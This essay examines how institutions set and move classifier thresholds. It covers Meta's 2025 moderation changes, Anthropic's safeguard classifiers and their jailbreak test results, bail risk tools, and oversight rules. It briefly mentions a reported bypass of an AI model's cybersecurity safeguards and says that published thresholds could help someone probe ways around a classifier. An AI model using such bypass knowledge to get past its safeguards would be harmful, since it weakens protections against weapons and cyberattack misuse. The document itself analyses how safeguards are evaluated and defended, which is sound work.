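Social media companies and AI developers often hear that their software flags too much, whereas British police forces complained that face search gave them too few matches. These firms use classifiers, programs that score how likely a post or request is to break the rules, and block whatever scores at or above a threshold. A user whose harmless post disappears knows at once that the software was wrong, and can complain, leave or write to a politician. The person harmed by a missed post may not know that a filter should have caught it. In bail decisions the misses are the visible errors, so it makes sense that courts mostly face pressure to detain more people while these firms face pressure to block less.

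### Meta's decision of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg (2025) announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that his company Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would remove less content. He said that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. He also gave political reasons, saying that the recent US elections felt like a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech and that he wanted to work with President Trump against foreign governments that demand censorship.

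Three of the changes affect the number of false alarms:

- Meta would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before they took anything down.
- The filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations. For lesser violations, Meta would wait until somebody reported the post.
- Meta would drop some of its rules on topics such as immigration and gender.

The first change raises the threshold. The second effectively does too, because switching off a filter is the same as setting its threshold too high for any post to reach. The third changes what counts as a violation. Zuckerberg acknowledged "a tradeoff" in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

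Zuckerberg named drugs, terrorism and child exploitation as things Meta takes very seriously. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that enforcement could stop in 97% of key policy areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. The Center is a campaign group, and the 97% is a share of policy areas, not of posts. Meta also kept some proactive filtering of lesser harms for teenagers, such as hiding bullying.

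Trump's supporters and the EFF, a civil liberties group, both complained about wrongful removals. The EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes, and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

### A better classifier or a higher threshold

A firm can reduce false alarms by building a classifier that is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, or by raising the threshold on its existing classifier. A better classifier can do this without increasing the miss rate, whereas a higher threshold leads to more misses.

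Suppose an AI developer receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier gives a score of 0.7 or more to 300 harmless requests and 85 dangerous ones. Another 1,700 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones score between 0.5 and 0.7. The last column of the table shows precision, the share of blocked requests that were dangerous.

| Version | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
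| Original classifier, threshold 0.5 | 2,000 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Original classifier, threshold 0.7 | 300 | 15 | 22% |
| Better classifier, same miss rate as the original | 300 | 5 | 24% |
| Worse classifier, very high threshold | 300 | 40 | 17% |

The developer could truthfully announce 85% fewer false alarms in any of the last three rows. Precision rises steeply in all three, so it doesn't distinguish them well either. Readers can tell which change the developer made only from the number of misses.

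Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 1,700 false alarms and adds 10 misses. Under the cost rule, this is worth doing if a miss is less than 170 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easy to accept if a miss is a rude comment, but not if it is serious help with a biological weapon.

### What Meta's figures show

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March, it had halved mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

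Meta attributes the reduction to raising thresholds, requiring extra layers of review for some removals, switching off systems that made too many mistakes, and giving other classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate. So both explanations apply, but Meta didn't say how much of the reduction came from each. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) pointed out that Meta also didn't explain how it had calculated the halving.

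Over the same months, Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget. Removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018. If a company removes half as many posts and the same fraction of removals are wrong, it makes half as many mistaken removals without any improvement in its software. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) likewise warns that more removals mean more mistakes even when precision is stable.

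Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to include worldwide precision, which was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92% in the first half of 2026. These figures allow a rough check on the 75% reduction in US mistakes. If the share of removals that were wrong fell from two in ten to one in ten, that alone would halve the number of mistakes, and Meta would also have to halve its removals to reach 75%. If the share was already one in ten at the start, removals would have to fall by the full 75%. This estimate could be well off because it applies worldwide precision to US mistakes, but it suggests that Meta made fewer mistakes largely by removing less.

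Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff estimate precision by rechecking a sample of removed items. The sample contains no posts that the filters left up, so it can't reveal misses. The nearest thing Meta publishes to a measure of misses is prevalence, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks the rules. In the first quarter of 2025 it stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, which is the best evidence that Meta gave up little by removing less. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta blamed on a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more:

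| Period | Violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | n/a |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
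| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The second quarter of 2025 provides the clearest sign of a moved threshold, because Meta attributed the increase in violent content to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Meta later took measures to limit the increase. The latest prevalence figure is about three times the one from late 2024, but the longer trend is hard to interpret because Meta changed how reviewers label the samples during that time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company would also start using AI to measure prevalence.

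Prevalence depends on what people post and what the rules forbid, as well as on the classifiers. When Meta permits a kind of post that it used to ban, those posts stop counting as violations. SMEX, a digital rights group, therefore argues that the stable figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what was happening on the platforms. The objection is strongest for hate speech, where Meta rewrote the rules.

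Some later changes look more like the result of better classifiers. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the drop to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Overall precision on Facebook stayed at about 91%, but precision for nudity alone could still have fallen because the overall figure covers many kinds of content.

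False alarms can also increase without anyone deciding to block more. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled their number for what Meta calls "a very brief period".

None of these integrity reports gives the thresholds before or after January 2025, or the share of rule-breaking posts that the filters miss. Meta said it moved its thresholds, but without those figures outsiders cannot tell how far it moved them or how many harmful posts got through as a result.

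### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, responded in April 2025 with rulings on 11 cases. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure and without saying whether it had first studied the effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially those in armed conflict. The concern was reasonable because 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, and Meta's first two reports on mistakes covered only the United States.

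The cases included both missed violations and wrongful removals. Meta left up three posts advocating violence against immigrants and Muslims during the 2024 British riots, and the Board ordered it to remove them. In another case, Meta took down a drag artist's video because it mistook a word the artist used about themselves for a banned slur. These errors all came before the January changes, so they are not evidence about the new thresholds.

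The Board can overturn a decision about a particular post, but it can only make recommendations about enforcement systems, so Meta still sets the thresholds. The Board made 17 recommendations that day. Meta says it has committed to carrying out, or exploring whether it can carry out, 80% of the 326 recommendations it has answered so far.

### Classifiers that guard AI models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A missed case could do far more harm than one on Facebook, but many of the false alarms affect paying customers.

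Anthropic's earlier classifiers are a fairly clear example of technical improvement, because the company reported both kinds of error. In tests of the first system, attempts to trick Claude into answering forbidden questions succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, and refusals in ordinary use did not rise by a statistically significant amount. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first system refused 0.38% of real traffic, and this refusal rate and the system's computing costs limited where it could be used. The newer system refuses 0.05%, a reduction of about 87%. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no attack that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The paper describes the newer system as more robust than the first.

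A refusal rate includes some correct refusals as well as false alarms. But because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate.

Part of the improvement came from using two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and screens everything, and only what it flags goes to a slower, more accurate one. Anthropic explains that the first can therefore raise more false alarms, because users get a refusal only if the second also flags the content. British police similarly defend their low face-search threshold by pointing out that officers check each match.

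### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately accepted many more false alarms from its safeguards. The model was much better at biology and hacking than earlier public models, and the company did not want to delay the release until it had more precise classifiers. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

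When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it instead. This makes a false alarm less harmful, so the cost rule justifies a lower threshold. If answering a dangerous request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the firm should block anything with at least a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. A firm that follows the rule will then flag more harmless requests, though each false alarm will do less harm.

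Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the resulting band of blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin" and says this margin was much larger than in any previous launch. The company does not state a ratio for weighing false alarms against misses, but it follows the same reasoning, accepting more annoyance to users in return for fewer dangerous misses.

The 5% figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05% because a session may contain many requests. If each request in a session of 20 had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would include at least one flag. The average also doesn't show who is affected. If 3% of sessions were about biology, the classifiers could flag every one of them and stay under 5% overall.

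The day after Claude Fable 5's launch, Silicon Canals reported that the classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

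Users could complain about these blocks because they could see them. Anthropic had at first used safeguards hidden from users for some requests about developing advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false alarms, and its later admission that this was "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic made the safeguards visible, which should make mistakes easier to report, even if it also means more of them.

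### Pressure from the government and from users

Anthropic sets its own thresholds, but the US government pushed for stricter ones. On June 12, the government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic argued that the technique had only given access to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

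In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reported that fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's instructions to allow more harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

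This looks partly like the result of a better classifier, since Anthropic says the new one is better at telling harmless requests from ones that could serve good or bad ends. But the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology at launch. Blocks on questions about mitochondria were therefore often intended, and allowing those questions meant changing the rule rather than correcting the classifier. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous requests, leaving a smaller margin.

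The company says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it does not say how many dangerous requests the old and new versions miss. In the example above, a classifier that catches 95 of 100 dangerous requests and one that catches 85 would both fit that description. The announcement's 85% figure refers to all biology fallbacks, not just the mistaken ones.

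### Wider margins and fewer "false positives"

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Because it was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier could achieve both. Anthropic also changed the rule to let everyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

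The number of false positives also depends on the definition. The system card defines them as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block requests in the safety margin, so a harmless request there is not a false positive under this definition, and a wider margin could reduce the count. The August announcement, however, counts very low-risk requests in the margin as false positives. Under either definition, a user whose harmless question falls in the margin is blocked.

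The fallback system remains in place for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity, while Opus 5 answers those about biology, chemistry and advanced AI development. Neither answers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The company asks users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow the safeguards. These reports are useful evidence about false alarms, but people who get dangerous help because the safeguards missed their request are unlikely to report it, so the feedback favours looser settings.

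Developers can partly avoid the trade-off by vetting users. Anthropic gives approved biologists and security specialists access to models with fewer restrictions, which reduces false alarms for them without changing the threshold for everyone else. The risk then depends on how well the company checks who these users are.

Anthropic has published some evidence about misses in cybersecurity. At the June launch, it reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of the single-turn harmful cyber requests sent by an outside tester. But neither the August biology announcement nor the help page gives a threshold, a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for each subject. Anthropic has at least some of these figures, since it charges customers for certain requests that it blocks before Claude responds, in the categories where its false-alarm rates were lowest as of September 2026. It names those categories,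 which include biology, but does not publish the rates.

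## How to tell whether a threshold has moved and whether the move was justified

Suppose a court detains those of the 1,000 defendants from the first section who have a risk of 50% or more. A year later, the share it flags for detention has risen from 10% to 30%. It may have lowered its threshold, but there are at least two other possible explanations:

- **More high-risk defendants.** There are now 300 people with a 50% risk, because 200 of them have replaced people with a 5% risk.
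- **Inflated scores.** The defendants are the same and the threshold is still 50%, but the people with a 30% risk now score 50%. Perhaps police have started filing extra minor charges, which count as pending cases without making anyone more dangerous.

| | Flagged | Precision | Arrest rate among released people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original year | 100 | 50% | 13.9% |
| More high-risk defendants | 300 | 50% | 16.4% |
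| Lower threshold | 300 | 36.7% | 9.3% |
| Inflated scores | 300 | 36.7% | 9.3% |

Precision here is the share of flagged people whom police would have arrested again if released. It falls if the threshold has dropped but not if the defendants have become riskier. Inflated scores also lower precision, so to distinguish them from a lower threshold, the court has to check whether people with a given score get arrested as often as the score implies.

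Scores can also become wrong without any change in the share flagged. If a county starts texting people about their court dates and everyone's risk of missing court falls by a third, a cut-off meant for a 30% risk now flags people with a 20% risk, so the effective threshold has fallen even though nobody changed the tool.

The usual accuracy measure would not show this, because the tool still ranks people in the same order. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a similar pattern in lending, where the ranking held up but the predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes. The audit couldn't establish why. The paper suggests considering recalibration (adjusting the probabilities) before retraining the model. It also recommends setting the rules for interpreting the results in advance, so that analysts are less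 tempted to invent an explanation afterwards.

### Comparing two years from the outside

An outsider often knows only how many people a court released and how many of them police rearrested. Together these figures can be enough to detect a moved threshold, but neither is reliable by itself. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and those from another 64%, even though the bank applies the same cutoff to both, because the first group has more people far above it.

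They prove that the two figures together are much more informative. If a bank lends to a smaller share of one group, and the borrowers in that group repay more often, the bank must be holding that group to a higher standard, given one assumption about how risk is distributed. They wrote the proof with racial discrimination in mind, but it applies to any two groups, including one court's defendants in two different years. If the court releases a smaller share of defendants than before, and a smaller share of those it releases are arrested, it has become stricter. In the table, the release rate falls from 90% to 70% in all three scenarios. The arrest rate among released people falls if the threshold is lowered or the scores are inflated, but rises if the defendants have become riskier.

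The assumption is that the mix of defendants shifts in one direction. If both years' defendants are pooled, the share who come from the later year must either keep rising or keep falling as risk increases. The assumption fails if the later year has more people at both extremes, for example because police have stopped arresting people for mid-level offences. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on loans, law school applicants, bail and police stops, but they were comparing racial groups, so a court would need to check it for the years it is comparing.

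This test can't distinguish a deliberate change from an error, because inflated scores lower the effective threshold too. It also gives only the direction of the change. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) describes the threshold test, which is meant to estimate the thresholds themselves from how often police search people and how often those searches find something. Gaebler and Goel warn that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the statistical model.

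### Rescoring the same cases

An agency with its own records can do better. A reasonable monitoring procedure would be to:

1. Keep a dated copy of every version of the points, cut points, matrix and bypass rules, along with the scoring instructions.
2. Choose a fixed set of past cases and rescore them under each version.
3. Record the share of people flagged and the number of overrides in each direction, by office and type of charge.
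4. Compare decisions and outcomes for people just below and just above each cut point.

The most useful step is to rescore the same people using the same records, because any change in the share flagged must then come from the rules. If the court rescored its original 1,000 defendants with a lower threshold, the number flagged would rise from 100 to 300. If the increase came from riskier defendants or extra minor charges instead, the number would stay at 100.

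Conversely, the agency can apply the old rules to new cases. *Temporal Portability of Numeric User Metadata on Twitter* (2026) uses this method, setting a threshold in one quarter and measuring how the share of users above it changes in a later one. Suppose the number of defendants with a 50% risk doubles to 200 and the court also lowers its threshold to 30%, so that the share flagged rises from 10% to 40%. The old threshold would have flagged 20% of the new defendants, so 10 points of the increase come from the change in defendants and 20 from the lower threshold. But inflated scores would look like riskier defendants in this calculation, so the agency still needs to check outcomes and have someone independent rescore a sample of new cases from the original files.

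The agency should rescore people under complete versions of the rules as well as test each change separately, because some changes have an effect only in combination, like ICE's 2014 changes to the drug possession points and the low-risk range. It also needs to keep everyone's answers and points, not just the final risk level, which was all the federal Bureau of Prisons recorded for a time.

Comparing people just above and just below the cut point can reveal overrides, which rescoring doesn't detect. If people just above it used to be detained much more often than people just below it, and the gap has since shrunk, judges are probably paying less attention to the recommendation. The arrest rate of people released just below the cut point shows roughly how much risk the court is accepting. If the cut point is supposed to represent a 30% risk and only 12% of these people are arrested, the court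 is detaining people at a much lower risk than it intended.

### Judging the move by the people it affects

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% adds 2.33 false alarms for each extra arrest prevented among the 200 people the change affects (see the first section). The ratio for all 300 people the court now detains is only 1.73, which makes the change look better than it is, because the court would have detained 100 of them anyway. A court that thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm should reject the change, because 2.33 is more than 2, but it would approve the change if it used the ratio for all 300.

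Unfortunately, the 200 people affected are also the ones whose behaviour on release the court can no longer observe. A court that becomes more lenient gets new evidence about the people it starts to release, but a court that becomes stricter loses evidence. A mistaken tightening is therefore harder to discover than a mistaken loosening. (Online platforms have an easier time, because their staff can check a sample of posts on both sides of the threshold without changing what happens to any of them.)

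One partial solution is to use records from before the change, when the court was still releasing these people. This works if neither the defendants nor police practice has changed much since. Another is to look at people whom judges released against the recommendation. But judges presumably released them because they seemed safe, so their arrest rate will probably understate the risk of those they detained.

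### The Utah trial

A randomised trial avoids much of this problem by comparing whole groups, including the people in jail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in four Utah counties, covering 9,855 first-arrest cases. The trial randomised whether the judge saw a defendant's PSA scores and recommendation. Judges held no hearing at this stage and worked online from the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement, any criminal history they looked up, and the PSA if they had it.

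| Share of all cases | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Cash bail, although the PSA recommended release without it | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| New arrest or citation within two years | About 16% | About 17% |

(The last row is a weighted average of the rates that Imai and colleagues give for each combination of decision and recommendation.)

The two groups of defendants should be alike, so the difference in release rates means seeing the PSA made judges more lenient. They were still much stricter than the tool. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation imposed cash bail anyway in 72% of cases, compared with 80% when they couldn't see it. For every 1,000 cases, showing the PSA led to about 53 more releases without cash bail and 8 more people with a new arrest or citation. The increase of 8 could be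 due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small decrease to an increase of about 23.

Raw rates of new arrests or citations can't show how often judges were right about individuals, as Imai and colleagues point out. When judges did not see the PSA but it would have recommended release, 14.0% of the people they gave cash bail had a new arrest or citation, compared with 9.8% of those they released without it. The judges may have spotted danger that the tool missed, but cash bail may itself have changed how people behaved, and people in jail can't be arrested for a new crime on the street.

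### Risk under each decision

Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score is not enough to decide who should get cash bail, because it predicts only what happens without cash bail. They distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who would not be arrested either way, those who would be arrested either way, those whose arrest cash bail would prevent, and those who would be arrested only if they got cash bail (perhaps because jail cost them a job). A triage score would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each group.

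The cost rule in the first section assumed that detention always prevents an arrest. If cash bail lowers someone's risk from p₀ to p₁, and an arrest is equally bad in either case, cash bail is worth imposing when

p₀ − p₁ ≥ C_bail / C_arrest

where C_bail is the cost of imposing cash bail and C_arrest the cost of an arrest. Say the ratio is 10%. One defendant's risk would fall from 30% to 28% with cash bail, and another's from 15% to 3%. A court that looked only at p₀ would impose it on both. Under this rule, it should impose it only on the second defendant, who has the lower risk. So even accurate evidence that a group is dangerous doesn't fully justify lowering a threshold for it. The court also needs to know how much good the intervention does.

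The paper tests how conclusions about the Utah judges depend on the assumed costs, and doesn't construct a triage score for real use. These costs include an extra penalty, called regret, for imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A higher assumed cost of cash bail widens the range of assumptions under which judges do better with the PSA, which makes sense because the PSA made them more lenient. Adding a little regret has a similar effect, but the effect weakens as the regret grows. Under some assumptions, the data favour neither using the PSA nor going without it. The best simple decision rule that Imai and colleagues found would impose less cash bail than the judges did at some assumed costs and more at others.

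Comparing judges with and without the PSA requires little more than the randomisation, but evaluating an untried rule requires the stronger assumption that the researchers can see everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This assumption is fairly plausible in Utah because the judges worked from files, which the researchers obtained. The researchers also used a language model to account for the text of the officers' statements. The assumption would be much less plausible in a court where the judge meets the defendant.

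### Cautious extrapolation

Most agencies apply a fixed rule, so they have no data on the alternatives. The Dane County trial, for example, randomised whether the judge saw the PSA, but the threshold for the violence flag was always 4 points, so nobody can directly observe what would have happened if a person with 5 points had not been flagged.

Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by looking for changes that would be safe even if the unknown outcomes were bad. They estimate the effect of showing the PSA at each number of points, then assume that the effect can change only by a limited amount from one number to the next. This gives a range of possible effects for the cases they can't observe. They choose the threshold that does best, compared with the existing one, at the worst end of that range. If no change looks safe, they keep the current rule.

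They found that the threshold for the flag could rise from 4 to 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. Showing judges the PSA meaningfully affected new violent arrests only among people with 6 points, but it increased cash bail by more than 30 percentage points among people with more than 4. The threshold of 6 holds under every limit they tried if a new violent arrest is counted as up to 7 times as bad as a flag. With a moderately cautious limit, the method returns to a threshold of 4 once an arrest is counted as 13 times as bad.

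In a survey cited to illustrate realistic ratios, half of the respondents rated being assaulted as bad as between five days and six months in detention, which makes an assault between one-sixth and six times as bad as a month in jail. All of these ratios would support a change, but a flag is usually less harmful than a month in jail, so the right ratio for flags may be higher.

The same method gave almost no guidance on the rest of the tool. The scores for missed court dates and new arrests have six levels each, which leaves too little overlap to learn from. For the cash bail matrix, one important group contained only three cases. The method therefore mostly kept the existing rules, but Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the rules are good. An agency shouldn't cite such a result to validate its current threshold.

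### Reusing an old validation study

Agencies often rely on a study done before they last changed the threshold. Its findings about how well the scores rank people should still apply, because the ranking doesn't depend on the threshold. With the original case records, the agency can also recalculate how many people the new threshold would flag, but it can't calculate how judges would react.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that judges' willingness to follow a tool may depend on how the tool is set up. In one of the paper's models, judges can respond to only so many high-risk warnings, and they follow the tool less as warnings become more common. Suppose a judge who disagrees with the tool defers to it 60% of the time when there are no warnings, and this rate falls linearly to 0% when every case has one. If the tool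 flags 10% of cases, the judge defers 54% of the time. If the county lowers the threshold so that the tool flags 30%, the judge defers 42% of the time. A study done at the old threshold would overstate the tool's influence at the new one.

A trial can mislead in the same way even if the threshold doesn't change. If the judge sees the tool's output in only half of the cases, as in Dane County, a tool that flags 30% of people produces warnings in only 15% of the judge's cases. The judge then defers to a warning 51% of the time, compared with an expected 42% once the county uses the tool for everyone.

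Raji and Liu tested the idea by simulating several judges with the Dane County data and setting the threshold for recommending detention at a score of 3, 4, 5 or 6. The tool's measured effect on decisions changed with the threshold, but its effect on how often decisions were correct hardly did. According to the main text, a lower threshold made the effect on decisions smaller, but an appendix reports the opposite, so the direction is unclear. The simulated judges also follow the model's assumptions by design, so the result is not evidence that real judges do. It is still a good reason not to assume that a tool's measured effect will hold at a different threshold. Dane County has changed its matrix since the trial, so even there, judges no longer receive the set of recommendations that was studied.

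## Rules that control changes to a threshold

An institution that finds its threshold has moved has to decide whether to keep the new one. The contrast between New Jersey's courts and Britain's police chiefs suggests that, in these cases, the decision depended heavily on who had to approve a change. Institutions can choose from several safeguards, each of which prevents a different problem.

### What each safeguard stops

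| Safeguard | What it prevents | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner, separate from those who want more or fewer flags | People moving the threshold to suit their own workload or reputation | Overrides, and pressure on the owner |
| Written reasons stated as a cost ratio | Changes based only on anecdotes or staff complaints | A ratio chosen afterwards to fit the change |
| Public notice before the change | Secret changes | Bad changes made openly |
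| Revalidation after the change | Reliance on a study done at the old threshold | Harm done before the results arrive |
| An expiry date for emergency changes | Temporary settings that stay because nobody revisits them | Routine renewal |
| Outside audit | Errors in the points, data or code | Anything the auditor doesn't measure |
| A right to challenge in court | Unlawful rules and wrong scores | Most misses, because the people they harm can seldom sue |

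A separate threshold owner would have made the most difference at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which changed its detention tool partly to match the decisions of the supervisors the tool was supposed to guide. But separation doesn't help if people can bypass the owner. Kentucky's legislature was quite separate from the judges, who still moved the effective threshold by overriding its recommendation.

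If an agency publishes how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, others can later check its threshold against that ratio. Suppose a county announces that a miss is as bad as four false alarms, which implies a threshold of 20%. A year later, it finds that only 12% of the people released just below its cut point were arrested. Detaining people at a 12% risk makes sense only if a miss is at least 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The county then has to raise the cut point or admit that it has changed its mind about the harms. Without a published ratio, it could keep the cut point by saying that 12% seemed reasonable.

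Few officials want to state how many people they would jail needlessly to prevent one crime. None of the institutions in the earlier sections is known to have published such a ratio before it moved its threshold. A range, such as three to six people per crime prevented, would be easier to defend and would still rule out many changes.

Public notice can conflict with security. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon could perhaps use the exact threshold of an AI developer's classifier to test ways around it, so the developer might publish its error rates instead. The argument for withholding the threshold is much weaker for courts and police. A defendant can't change his past convictions after reading a scoring sheet, and knowing that the face-search threshold is 0.80 would be of little use to a burglar.

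An expiry date on a threshold change restores the previous setting, even when the new one is better. If Britain's police chiefs had treated their September 2024 increase as an emergency measure with a 60-day limit, the old, more biased threshold would have returned automatically. An expiry date is therefore most useful when the institution must also publish evidence on both settings before the deadline.

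Courts are better at correcting false alarms than misses, because people harmed by a false alarm can sue and the possible future victims of a miss cannot. Hassan Travis, a New Jersey defendant, got the state's Supreme Court to limit the weight of charge-based detention recommendations. Someone whom a released defendant might rob the next year could not have sued to give those recommendations more weight.

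There is hardly any direct evidence that these safeguards improve thresholds. The institutions in these cases differed in many ways besides whether they had a safeguard. The federal prisons' risk tool had an annual review and a committee of outside experts, but the Bureau of Prisons still changed the tool's cut points without telling the public. Indiana would be a good place for a proper test, because its counties share a risk tool but write their own matrices. The state could introduce a public-notice rule county by county in random order, then compare how often the matrices changed and how the people affected behaved.

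### Guidance for pretrial tools

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which supports users of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), recommends balancing the competing interests rather than looking for an owner who has none. Its *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* has a local team of officials, defence lawyers and victim services fill in the matrix. The team also maps every decision from the first police contact to the conditions of release, and records who makes each one. A subcommittee can draft the result, but the full team should approve it.

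The members also need to know the law. Elizabeth Trosch, the chief district court judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, recalls in the guide that many participants there, including a lot of judges, did not fully know the state's release statutes and had come to presume detention. A team like that could easily build the same presumption into its new matrix.

APPR wants these decisions made by consensus. This protects defendants from a matrix written by prosecutors alone, but it also favours the existing matrix, because any member who likes it can block a change. If the first version was too strict, the defence lawyers may never get it changed.

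APPR's review schedule has three parts:

- The team reviews and updates its written policies every year.
- It checks whether staff are using the PSA as intended, first before launch, again six months later, and then every six to 12 months.
- It validates the PSA against local outcomes every one to three years.

The checkers can include people who are "dubious about" the PSA. APPR tells the checkers to look for minutes and other documents instead of relying on memory.

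Under this guidance, the team may not move a threshold by changing the points or score conversions, but it can do so fairly easily by rewriting the matrix. The validation schedule doesn't require a new study after a rewrite, so a county that rewrote its matrix just after one study could wait three years for the next.

Changing the list of offences that count as violent can also move the threshold, because the list affects who gets the PSA's violence flag. APPR requires counties to build the list from the researchers' definition of violence, not from state law or their own views, and to update it whenever the state changes its laws. Under that rule, New Jersey's prosecutors would have had to show that gun possession fitted the definition, not just that they considered it dangerous, to have it counted as violent.

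*Pretrial*, a guide from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, also treats the matrix as a product of consensus. It interprets a high override rate as a sign of disagreement and advises the county to rebuild the consensus or adjust the matrix. Adjusting the matrix to fit the overrides is roughly what ICE did in 2014, so a county should look at outcomes before adjusting it. The guide does recommend tracking how defendants in each box of the matrix behave. In a small county the figures will be very rough, because the PSA's two six-point scales can divide defendants among up to 36 boxes. If police arrest six of the 30 people in one box, the true arrest rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 37%. The county would have to combine neighbouring boxes or several years of data to say much about the threshold.

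### The EU AI Act: dates and duties

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on changes to a system after its launch, but most of them don't apply yet. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas that include employment, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The list would probably cover most of the tools in the earlier sections if European authorities used them. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that July the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027. It set August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

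Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A police force could therefore install a system in 2027 and change its threshold repeatedly until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless regulators decide that a new threshold is a significant change in design. The force could reasonably argue that it isn't, because the software would be the same.

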